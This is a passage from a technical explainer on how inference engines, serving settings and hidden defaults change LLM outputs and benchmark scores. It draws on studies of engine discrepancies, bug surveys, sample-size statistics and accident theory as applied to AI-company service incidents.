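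Multiplying every adjustment by $k$ would seem to solve the problem, but Yu and colleagues show why this exact correction is unstable. They rewrite the ratio as

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the training software's odds for the token divided by the engine's odds, where odds are a probability divided by its complement. If the training software's odds are three times the engine's, a token with $p = 0.1$ has a ratio of 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, while a token with $p = 0.99$ has a ratio of only 1.02. A few unlikely tokens can therefore get very large ratios and dominate an update. On one mixture-of-experts model, the theoretical limit on the error of the exact correction was more than twenty times the limit on the variance without any correction.

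Developers therefore usually cap the ratio. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 2.0 as a typical cap and describes a stricter method that ignores any token above it. In the example, a cap of 2.0 reduces the unlikely token's ratio from 2.8 to 2.0 and leaves the other token's at 1.02. Yu and colleagues use a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, which is tighter for tokens to which the model gives a high probability. With $\lambda = 1$, the caps are 1.9 and 1.01, which reduce both ratios. This method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

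Even this correction was sensitive to rounding. For very confident tokens, the cap was at first narrower than the precision of the stored probabilities, so rounding errors triggered it. Average accuracy rose from 29.02 to 34.78 when the researchers set a minimum width.

Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself. *FP8-RL* (2026), a paper on training with 8-bit numbers, lists several, including using fp16 in both the inference engine and the training software. For mixture-of-experts models, developers can also record which sub-networks the engine used for each token and make the training software use the same ones.

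Once a mismatch has damaged the weights, a better engine can only prevent further damage, and developers have to return to an earlier copy of the weights or retrain. An engine with a real bug could cause the same kind of damage.

The case also raises the question of whether the training software or the engine should count as the reference implementation. If the developer will serve the finished model on vLLM, users will get vLLM's probabilities, which is a reason not to treat the training software as correct by default. The experiments with VeXact suggest that training can fit the model to quirks of the training software's arithmetic, so that the model improves by that software's calculations without giving better answers in the engine.

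### What needs a convention

The distinction between weights and serving stack holds in all these cases. Anthropic fixed each of its three problems without changing the weights, whereas a model damaged by reinforcement learning stays damaged on any engine. The phrase "run as intended" is harder to apply, because someone has to specify what was intended and in how much detail.

"Inference-time" should cover both the inference layer and the harness, provided that investigators name the layer at fault in the incident report. "Unintended" should describe what the software did rather than how well a decision turned out, so the length limit was a bad decision unless it broke a written requirement. A provider's specification should include the numerical precision of the weights. When a fault in an engine has changed the weights, investigators should record both the training failure and its inference-time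 origin.

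## How far the serving software alone can move results

Two inference engines can both work correctly and still give different answers from the same weights. Engineers can recognise a bug from its effect on test scores only if they know how far scores move without one. Several experiments published in 2026 measured this by changing only the serving software. Most scores moved by a few percentage points or less, and the largest shifts came from settings rather than rounding.

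### Why correct code can give different answers

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that the same question can get different answers at a temperature of zero, even when people run an open engine such as vLLM on their own hardware. At that setting the engine always picks the highest-scoring token, so the answers should be identical.

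Part of the reason is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, as described earlier. In Willison's (2025) summary of the post, that order changes between runs because the load on the server changes, and with it the size of the batch. A common guess was that the cause was a chip's many cores finishing at unpredictable moments, but the calculations in a language model rarely depend on which core finishes first.

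Batch size can affect the result of a sum. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits and a kernel has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. When the batch is large, every core has plenty of work, so one core adds the four numbers from left to right. Each 0.4 disappears in rounding, and the total is 100. When the batch is small, the kernel splits the sum between two cores to keep both busy. One core gets 100 and the other gets 0.8, and their total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Each method gives the same total every time, and neither contains a mistake. But the batch size depends on how many other people send requests at the same moment, which users can't control.

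The cache and the choice of kernel matter for the same reason. An engine that reuses cached results for the start of a prompt processes the prompt in different pieces from one that computes everything from scratch, and two kernels for the same operation may divide their sums differently.

These tiny differences usually have no effect, because the top token scores well above the rest. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can reverse their order. Every later token is then generated from different text, and the two answers may never converge.

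Verma tested this with one prompt on Qwen3-8B at temperature zero. The prompt ran alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, starting at the 58th token. In later repeats the model gave the same text every time, so the difference was not reliably reproducible. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b varied more, giving three or four different answers across the batches. A test with one prompt can show that batch size changes an answer, but not how often it does.

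### Five engines, one set of weights

Pape and colleagues compared whole engines by running five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Transformers as the reference. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), SimpleQA Verified (facts) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

The researchers removed as many other differences as they could. Every engine received the same prompt text, used 16-bit weights, ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip and handled one request at a time at temperature zero. They repeated each test with 12 random seeds, and outside SimpleQA, most scores were identical across all 12.

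The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the six programs.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

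The largest gap is 16.6 points, between the DeepSeek model's GSM8K scores of 78.5% in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. A gap that large is unusual. The median of the 20 gaps is about 3.3 points, and seven are one point or less. Only three are above six points, and Ollama had the lowest score in all three. Without Ollama, the GSM8K gap would shrink to 0.7 points for Llama and 4.9 for the DeepSeek model.

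Some of the mid-sized gaps are also based on very few questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a gap of 3.5 points is a net difference of seven answers. More random seeds don't help, because every run uses the same questions.

However, two engines can have similar scores and still answer many questions differently. If one gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, and the other does the reverse, their scores are equal. With the DeepSeek model, Ollama and Transformers gave different final answers to 27% of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, or more than 360.

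The engine rarely changed which model scored higher. Pape and colleagues compared the models' ranking in each engine with their ranking in Transformers and found the same order in 19 of 20 cases. In the exception, on GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points in Transformers but lost to it by 0.5 in LMDeploy.

The gaps also appeared on another Nvidia chip, the L40, where the largest on GSM8K was 17.2 points, and they barely changed when the researchers used a temperature of 0.7 instead of greedy decoding. With batches of four requests, the researchers could test only Transformers, LMDeploy, SGLang and vLLM, which differed by 0.2 points for Llama and 4.6 for the DeepSeek model. None of these tests reproduces the constantly changing load of a commercial service, and all the models are much smaller than the leading ones.

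### Hidden defaults and numerical drift

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one feature of an engine at a time. Much of Ollama's deficit came from two defaults.

One problem concerned the special token that many models expect at the start of their input. The researchers supplied the complete prompt and set Ollama to leave it unchanged, but Ollama still added a start token. Models whose chat template already supplies one presumably received two. Removing the extra token raised Llama's GSM8K score from 74.3% to 82.6%. LMDeploy also added a start token for the DeepSeek model, which lowered its score by 4.7 points.

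Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. The penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, typically by dividing their logits by 1.1 when they are positive. This discourages endless loops, but a mathematical solution often has to repeat numbers. Suppose the correct next token is a "7" that has already appeared and has a logit of 20, while the highest-scoring token that hasn't appeared has a logit of 19. The penalty reduces 20 to about 18.2, so the engine picks the wrong token even at a temperature of zero. Switching the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score from 61.9% to 73.5%.

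The next table shows, in percentage points, how much several such changes affected the DeepSeek model. CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of chip operations that an engine can replay to save time.

| Change | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden defaults** | | |
| Remove Ollama's extra start token | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| Switch off Ollama's repetition penalty | +11.7 | +1.5 |
| Remove LMDeploy's extra start token | +4.7 | 0 |
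| **Numerical changes** | | |
| Switch off Ollama's prefix caching | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| Switch off llama.cpp's prefix caching | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Switch off vLLM's CUDA graphs | +0.2 | −1.5 |
| Make LMDeploy break ties consistently | +0.1 | −3.5 |

The effects of the two Ollama defaults probably overlap. Their separately measured GSM8K gains add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap between Ollama and Transformers.

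Removing a hidden default never lowered a score in these tests, for this model or the others, but numerical changes raised some scores and lowered others. The last row shows the effect of changing how LMDeploy chooses between two tokens with exactly the same logit. Its choice normally depends on the timing of parallel calculations, whereas PyTorch, the library underneath Transformers, always takes the token with the lower number. When LMDeploy was made to follow PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model answered seven fewer GPQA questions correctly. Neither rule is closer to the model's weights, because the weights give the tied tokens equal scores.

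The direction of a score change is therefore a better clue to a bug than its size. On GPQA Diamond, switching off prefix caching in Ollama changed the score more than switching off the repetition penalty. An engineer who saw only a three-point change on that benchmark could not tell whether it came from a harmful setting or from rounding. Larger tests across several models and benchmarks make it easier to distinguish the two.

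Not all hidden defaults are bugs. Ollama's developers chose the repetition penalty, so by the definition used here it is a product decision, though it suits some tasks badly. The extra start token is much closer to a bug, because the user had explicitly asked for an unaltered prompt.

The researchers also looked for a faulty layer inside the models that might explain the remaining differences, and found none. Small discrepancies from the kernels built up from layer to layer until a different token ranked first. Operators could avoid this by serving everyone from the reference implementation, but it runs much more slowly. On the same chip, Transformers generated about 12 tokens per second with Qwen3 30B, and SGLang about 137.

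Readers of research papers usually can't correct for the engine's effect on results. Pape and colleagues used a language model to examine 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose experiments ran open models. Of the 2,257 papers that offered no code, only 36% named the engine. Among the code repositories with usable contents, about a third did not specify the software needed to run them.

### Changing one part of one engine

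An engine's attention backend is the set of kernels that computes attention. Verma switched vLLM between two backends, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, which compute the same mathematical operation. Verma kept everything else the same, including a temperature of zero.

On 256 GSM8K questions, the switch changed the text of 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers. In similar tests, it changed 39% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 43% of Mistral 7B's. When Verma reran Qwen3-8B with the same backend, less than 1% of the answers changed, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the result.

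The scores changed much less than the text. Qwen3-8B got 90.2% right with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of six questions, which is too few to show that one backend is better. Most of the altered answers must have been right with both backends or wrong with both.

Verma studied the effect on correctness more thoroughly for prefix caching, using five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions and three models. Switching the cache on changed between 34% and 47% of the generated texts. The average score fell by 0.1 points for Qwen3-8B, rose by 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and stayed the same for Qwen3.5-9B. Both changes were smaller than the variation between question sets.

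Even with no bug, caching made some of Llama's answers worse while slightly raising its average score. It turned about 2.0% of the answers from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. In a set of 200, that is about four correct answers lost and six gained.

Different wording is therefore poor evidence of a bug. Even a wrong answer that becomes right on another server doesn't prove that the original server was faulty.

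Zine, Coignion and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Attention to Detail*. They ran five models in vLLM with different combinations of attention backends and caching settings, and measured accuracy on two benchmarks. The backend and prefix caching each made a statistically significant difference in six of the ten model-benchmark pairs. Caching raised the programming scores of three models and lowered those of two.

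Zine and colleagues' most striking result came from questions about long documents. Qwen3 4B scored between 0.37 and 0.43 out of 1 with FlashInfer, and between 0.20 and 0.35 with two versions of FlashAttention. But the test had only 30 questions, and the models sampled at a temperature of 0.4. Zine and colleagues accept that the differences may be statistical noise. Verma's experiment is stronger evidence about caching, since it used 1,000 questions per model and no random sampling.

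### Output limits and other defaults

An ordinary setting can affect results far more than any kernel. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K questions several times, changing only the maximum answer length.

| Maximum output, in tokens | Answers cut off | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

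With eight tokens, the model got one question right. Its ability was the same in every row, but a short limit stopped it before it could state an answer. Reasoning models need an even higher limit. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them for reasoning on average, and it scored 8.4%.

Accidentally setting such a limit on a live service would be an inference-time bug with a large effect on scores. It would also be easy to find, because the engine can detect when the limit cuts off an answer. If scores fell as the number of cut-off answers jumped, the limit would be the first thing to suspect.

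The grading program can mislead engineers in a similar way. Verma graded one saved set of GSM8K answers with three rules for finding the final number in the text, and the scores ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. No user would notice a fault in a grading program, but engineers have to rule one out before they blame the server.

Default output limits also differ widely between engines. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists defaults of 16 tokens in vLLM, 20 in Transformers and no limit in Ollama. With a 16-token limit, Verma's model answered only 1.4% of the questions correctly.

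Masoudian and colleagues ran three models of roughly one billion parameters through five software setups and six benchmarks. Like Pape and colleagues, they found that the effect depended heavily on the model. At temperature zero, Gemma 3 differed from the reference by an average of 0.01 or less in every setup, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.2 differed by 0.055 in Ollama and by 0.049 in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications. LangChain used the same weights and engine as the reference, so the difference came from how it handled the prompt. The Ollama result is harder to interpret because it came from a converted copy of the weights.

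By one estimate, the software itself accounts for about 39% of the variance between setups at default settings. The rest comes from random sampling and differences between the defaults. The estimate comes from comparing the variance at default settings with the variance at a temperature of zero and a common output limit.

That 39% may be too high. Masoudian and colleagues found that vLLM matched the reference almost exactly for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen2.5, and they attribute the Qwen difference to vLLM's kernels. But their list of defaults shows a repetition penalty of 1.1 for Qwen in the reference and none in vLLM, and they don't list the penalty among the settings for the temperature-zero tests. If they left it at its default, some of the difference they attribute to the kernels comes from another hidden default.

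### Surveys of reported bugs

Experiments like these measure the effect of a known change. To learn which faults occur in real engines, researchers have studied public records where developers discuss problems.

Gu and colleagues searched GitHub for vLLM and SGLang bug reports containing words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" or "garbage". They checked the reports by hand and identified 90 silent errors, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang. Developers had closed 70 of these, which the researchers classified by symptom and cause.

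The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score even though the text looked normal. Other errors produced nonsense or endless repetition, gave different results for identical inputs, or broke the format of tool requests.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's general framework | 30.6% | Errors in scheduling simultaneous work |
| The engine's version of a particular model | 25.5% | A wrong setting or chat template |
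| Kernels | 24.5% | Errors in attention code |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Rounding errors that build up in a long sum |

These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 70, so some errors probably count under more than one cause.

This collection includes the Gemma 3 attention fault in vLLM described earlier, which produced wrong answers that looked normal. SGLang had a bug in the same feature. It used the wrong setting for how far back Gemma 3's attention could reach, and the model produced garbage, which users would have noticed much sooner.

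Such faults are easier to distinguish from rounding error in the outputs of an engine's components than in benchmark scores. Gu and colleagues divided the error in each component's output by the rounding error expected from a low-precision format. The ratio was nearly always below 1.5 for correct components and ranged from about 3 to more than 1,000 for the faulty ones they reproduced.

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 929 bugs of every kind in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. The bugs came from random samples of closed bug reports up to December 2024, excluding reports that did not describe a bug in the engine. About 65% caused a crash, and 13% caused unexpected output. Unexpected output made up 18% of the bugs that appeared while an engine was running a model, as opposed to during installation or file conversion.

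Liu and colleagues classify only 1% of the bugs as "silent errors", but they use the term more narrowly than Gu and colleagues, for internal faults that the engine doesn't detect. In one case, llama.cpp converted a damaged model file into a new file without any warning. Liu and colleagues would classify most of the errors that Gu and colleagues call silent as unexpected output.

Of the 102 bugs that produced unexpected text, 36% involved garbled characters and 20% meaningless sentences. Another 17% gave inconsistent results even with all randomness switched off, and the rest produced text that was repetitive or the wrong length. More than half of the 102 bugs came from errors in implementing a function, such as a faulty calculation of word positions in vLLM. Others came from configuration. For example, TensorRT-LLM produced wrong tokens when a user converted a model to 8-bit numbers and then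 ran it in an engine set up for bf16.

Neither survey shows how often inference-time bugs occur, because both contain only problems that somebody noticed, reported and labelled as a bug. Crashes are hard to miss, so they are probably overrepresented among the 929. People report a small loss of accuracy only if they compare results carefully enough to notice it. Gu and colleagues searched specifically for complaints about quality, so their collection can't show what share of all bugs is silent. Both classifications also leave out open reports, which may include the faults that developers found hardest to explain.

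Neither survey can give a bug rate, because neither has a denominator such as the number of requests processed. A bug that affected one rare type of chip counts as much as one that affected every user of a popular model. The counts also can't be used to rank the engines. vLLM contributed 290 bugs to the sample of Liu and colleagues and llama.cpp contributed 124, but vLLM had 1,200 closed bug reports to draw from and llama.cpp had 184. An engine with more users, or with developers who label their reports more diligently, will appear to have more bugs.

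## Why these bugs are hard to anticipate

A bug can be hard to anticipate in several senses. It is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it with the knowledge available at the time. It is untested if nobody ran the system under the conditions that trigger it, with a check that could detect the result. It is undetected if it is already degrading answers without the operator's knowledge. Operators can address a lack of testing by running more tests, but an unpredictable bug would get past any test that engineers thought to write.

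The case for calling inference-time bugs hard to anticipate rests on five premises:

1. A serving stack has too many possible configurations to test them all.
2. The system that engineers test differs from the one that users get.
3. The condition that triggers a bug often lies outside the code that engineers changed.
4. A bug produces no error message, and a capable model often recovers from a bad token.
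5. Average scores are too noisy to reveal a fault that affects few requests.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both explained why they were slow to find faults in their own services.

### Too many configurations

Suppose an operator serves one model on three kinds of chip, at three levels of numerical precision, with four ways of dividing the model among chips and eight batch sizes. The prefix cache can be on or off, and requests can go to a server pool for short inputs or one for long inputs. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 1,152 configurations. Testing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would take eight days, and engineers would have to repeat the tests for every new version of the software.

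Real services can have far more settings. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of code on or off for some users, and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow over 10^18 combinations, although a service would use only a tiny fraction of them.

*The Foundation Cracks* (2025) examined 139 bugs in the Transformers library to find out why the library's tests had missed them. In 58 cases, the tests ran the faulty function but never with the inputs or settings that triggered the bug. For example, a test of the Idefics2 model ran it only with caching switched off, so nothing checked the caching code. When Gu and colleagues collected silent errors to reproduce, they left out 24 of 36 errors in models and kernels. Reproducing seven of the 24 required a particular family of chips, and nine required a model too large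 for the researchers' hardware. Four others required older software, or very specific input lengths or numbers of simultaneous requests.

But in the example above, an operator could test every possible pair of settings with only 32 well-chosen configurations, which would expose any bug that depends on just one or two settings. A bug that needs three particular settings could still go undetected, because those 32 tests cover at most 32 of the 72 combinations of chip, precision and batch size. Anthropic's compiler bug was of this kind because it needed a TPU, certain batch sizes and certain model configurations.

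In 45 of the 139 Transformers bugs, no test ran the faulty function in any configuration, so the number of configurations doesn't explain why testing missed them.

### Tests on a different system

Companies often test a new version on internal builds or separate servers, which can differ from the public product in ways that hide a bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce the Claude Code bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning. One ran only inside the company and changed how servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public build.

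The misrouting of August 2025 shows a simpler version of the problem. A test that goes straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the router is sending some users elsewhere. Anthropic ran regular evaluations at the time, but it decided to run them continuously on its production systems only after the incident. OpenAI likewise saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use of Codex. It then moved all its staff to the setup that customers had, so at least some staff had been using a different one.

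This premise reflects a choice more than a necessity, because both companies brought their tests closer to the public product once they decided to. Some difference will remain, however. Anthropic normally releases changes first to a small "canary" group, which uses the real system. But a canary release can't reproduce the load of a full release, and a short one may end before anyone encounters the conditions that trigger a bug.

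### Triggers outside the changed code

Engineers tend to focus their testing on the code they changed, but the trigger for a bug may be elsewhere. The August 2025 routing error affected few requests until a routine load-balancing change made it much worse. The compiler bug appeared when engineers removed an old workaround for a different defect. Whether it appeared also depended on neighbouring operations and debugging tools, so switching on the tools to study it could make it disappear.

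Load alone can trigger a bug. Liu and colleagues describe one in llama.cpp's version of Mirostat, a sampling method that keeps adjusting a running value as the model writes. The program shared one copy of this value among all its workers. The code worked with one conversation at a time, but when two ran at once, each kept changing the value that the other relied on. A test that sent one request at a time would have passed every time. Liu and colleagues attribute 39 of the bugs in their collection to mismanaged simultaneous work.

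Some triggers are easier to foresee than they first appear. Anthropic described sessions left idle for over an hour as a corner case, but it wrote the faulty change specifically for those sessions. Resuming one and continuing for several turns would have been an obvious test. Engineers also know that simultaneous requests cause bugs in all kinds of software. It would have been much harder to foresee that a workaround for one defect was hiding another with the same symptom.

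### Silent errors and capable models

A crash alerts engineers to a problem and often shows where it is, but many faults in language-model software produce no such signal. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures that users reported with open-source models, found that about a third involved poor text, such as incoherent or inaccurate answers. The study did not count failures that users did not recognise or report.

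Automated tests can miss a silent error even when they run the faulty code. In 36 of the 139 Transformers bugs, the tests ran every faulty line and still passed, because they checked the wrong thing or too little. Some tests in the library check only that loading a model returns something, so a model with scrambled weights would pass.

These bugs are even harder to detect when the model is capable. Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 did not show the decline that users described, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Suppose a fault inserts a wrong digit into a mathematical solution, and the model corrects it two lines later. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would mark the solution correct, but a user would see a muddled explanation. A similar slip in a computer program might stop it from running.

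That leaves users' complaints, which are noisy. Anthropic said early reports of both the 2025 and 2026 problems were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. For example, if a hypothetical service receives 10,000 ratings a day and 5% are negative when everything works, chance alone typically moves the daily total of 500 up or down by about 22. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and doubles their rate of negative ratings would add only four a day. If it affected 16% of requests, it would add 80, which is enough to stand out.

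The complaints also didn't point to one cause. In 2025 each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many users saw no problem. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. In 2026 the company began investigating complaints in early March, weeks before the bug that erased reasoning was introduced, so reports of that bug arrived during an investigation into something else.

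Anthropic's privacy controls also limit how and when its staff can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. These controls protect users, but when someone gets a bad answer and doesn't report it, engineers may have nothing to examine. Better tools can help. OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex so that its engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

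Silent errors can still leave traces in the output. Without knowing the right answer, a program can check for garbled characters, repeated text and most of the other symptoms that Liu and colleagues found. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English reply is easy to find once somebody thinks to check for it. Such checks are little help against a fault that leaves the text fluent but makes it wrong slightly more often.

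### Noise in average scores

To find a fault of that last kind, engineers have to compare scores, and an average score mixes the affected requests with all the others. Select Statistics, which offers an online calculator for such comparisons, gives the standard formula for the number of samples needed to tell two percentages apart. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the formula becomes

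$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers needed in each of two groups, one from before a change and one from after it. $p_1$ is the share of correct answers when the system works, and $p_2$ is the share when it has the fault. The factor 7.85 is the square of the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 (before rounding), the normal distribution values for the two chosen error rates.

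Suppose a model normally gets 80% of answers right, and a fault lowers this to 60% on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.84%. Detecting a drop that small would take a sample of about 980,000 answers in each of the two groups being compared.

| What engineers test | Accuracy with the fault | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
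| All requests, 0.8% of them affected | 79.84% | About 980,000 |
| All requests, 16% of them affected | 76.8% | About 2,600 |
| Only requests on the affected servers | 60% | About 80 |

Anthropic published the shares of 0.8% and 16% for its misrouted requests, at the start and in the worst hour. The fall from 80% to 60% is invented, because the company hasn't said how much worse the answers were. As a check on the last row, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a Cambridge research unit, gives a sample size of 83 per group for the same two percentages.

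The sample of 980,000 is more than 700 times the size of the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. It is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so when a fault affects one-twentieth as many requests, engineers need nearly 400 times as many answers to find it. Even if a fault affecting 0.8% of requests made every affected answer wrong, they would need about 62,000 answers per group.

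Testing each configuration separately avoids this dilution, but engineers don't know in advance which servers are faulty, so they would have to test every configuration. In the earlier example with 1,152 configurations, 80 answers for each would come to about 92,000 per group. But if each test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would get about 58 false alarms even if nothing was wrong. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm across all the tests to 5% would take about 240 answers per configuration, or 280,000 in all. That is still less than a third of 980,000, and it would also show which configuration was at fault.

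A more serious problem with this premise is that the formula assumes the two groups of answers are independent, but engineers usually give the old and new versions the same questions. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) argue that engineers should therefore compare the results question by question. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, provide no evidence of a decline. If the new version is no worse, each of the remaining questions should be as likely to favor one version as the other.

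For example, suppose two versions each answer the same 10,000 questions and get about half of them right. On 1,000 questions only one version is right, the old one on 530 and the new one on 470, so the score has fallen by 0.6 percentage points. If engineers treat the two scores as independent, they would probably dismiss the fall, because chance would produce one at least that large about 20% of the time. But if the versions were equally good, each of the 1,000 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and 1,000 tosses give 530 or more heads only about 3% of the time. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the new version is worse.

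For typical values like these, Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the scores as independent overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. They applied their test to a small Llama model after quantizing its KV cache and attention calculations. Accuracy fell by 0.79%, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 tries. They report that the method can detect drops as small as 0.3%.

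Some of the noise engineers complain about therefore comes from how they analyse their scores. But pairing doesn't solve the hardest case. In the example, a fault on 0.8% of requests lowered the average by only 0.16 points. If two working versions disagree on 10% of questions because of rounding and sampling, a paired comparison would still need about 310,000 questions to detect that drop. Pairing also requires both versions to answer the same question, so it works on a benchmark but not directly on users' conversations, which happen only once.

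### Foreseeable in kind

A sceptic can reply that these are ordinary software bugs. Other programs also have routers that use the wrong server, clean-up steps that repeat when they should run once, and values that two processes overwrite. Liu and colleagues found that both the symptoms and the causes of bugs were correlated across the five engines they studied, with coefficients above 0.5. Developers can therefore learn a good deal about the likely bugs in their own engine from those in another. *The Foundation Cracks* found a similar pattern in Transformers and vLLM. In both, the most common causes were misuse of programming interfaces and incorrectly implemented algorithms, which together explained well over half of the bugs. This is weaker evidence of a general pattern because vLLM builds on Transformers.

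Knowing the likely kinds of bug has not been enough to catch them early. Of 230 bug fixes in Transformers, only 14 were for bugs that made a test fail when developers introduced them. The true detection rate must be higher, because a bug that a developer catches before sharing the code leaves no later fix to count, but many foreseeable faults still got through.

Anthropic largely accepts this criticism. In its report on the 2025 bugs, it refers to "critical gaps that we should have identified earlier". After the 2026 problems, it asked its own models to review the code change that made Claude Code keep erasing reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The code therefore contained enough information to find the bug before release, though human and automated reviewers missed it. But the experiment had the benefit of hindsight. Opus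 4.7 was not yet public when the bug shipped, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it raises false alarms about harmless changes.

Inference-time bugs are easier to detect than training failures in one respect, because a reference implementation provides a standard of correct output. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o for flattery, it had no reference model known to give the right amount of praise. According to *The Foundation Cracks*, about a fifth of vLLM's own tests compare different implementations, versions or settings, often with Transformers as the standard, so vLLM may inherit any mistakes in Transformers. The larger limitation is that a reference doesn't show developers which of the many configurations to compare with it.

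### Latent conditions and normal accidents

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist Reason (1990) compared hidden weaknesses in nuclear plants, ferries and other systems to germs that a healthy body carries. Designers, managers and maintenance staff introduce these weaknesses, which do no damage until they combine with a local trigger. Reason thought it "virtually impossible to foresee all the local triggers", though people could and should anticipate some of them. But anyone with enough access and knowledge can inspect the weaknesses themselves.

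The compiler bug fits this description well. The faulty top-k operation was the hidden weakness, and removing the workaround was the trigger. Reason also observed that many layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who run it. Anthropic's workaround did this by hiding the deeper fault from engineers while protecting users from it.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. The bug that erased reasoning got through human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own daily use, although each of these safeguards catches many other mistakes.

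The practical advice is therefore to look for weaknesses instead of trying to guess every trigger. Reason said his theory would fail if people could identify such weaknesses only after an accident. Engineers probably could have identified the compiler bug earlier. A short program could reproduce the fault, so an engineer who had compared approximate with exact top-k at many batch sizes on a TPU might have found it without knowing what would later expose it.

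The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he developed a theory about systems with two properties. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* calls the first interactive complexity, which means parts can affect one another in unplanned ways, and the second tight coupling, which means there is too little slack to stop a failure from spreading. In such systems, small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer anticipated. The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it is rare.

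The compiler bug was so confusing because of interactive complexity: two unrelated defects could both remove the most probable token. Perrow adds in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that people often don't see an operator's action as an error until they understand the accident. Removing the workaround, for example, looked like sensible tidying at the time.

Warnings may also make sense only in retrospect. An engineer had described the dangerous sequence at Three Mile Island more than a year before it happened, but the people who received the report gave it low priority. The US nuclear regulator was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety events a year and had no reasonable way to analyse them. A company sorting through complaints about a chatbot faces a similar difficulty, because the complaints that describe a real fault look much like the rest.

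Tight coupling describes these systems less well. Engineers can reverse a change or withdraw a group of servers while the service keeps running, and none of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 spread far enough to stop the whole system. A serving stack is closer to a university, Perrow's example of a system that is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow noted that loose coupling makes warnings easier to miss. When one part of a service can fail without disturbing the others, fewer people notice, which may explain why these failures tend to reduce quality for a long time without drawing much attention.

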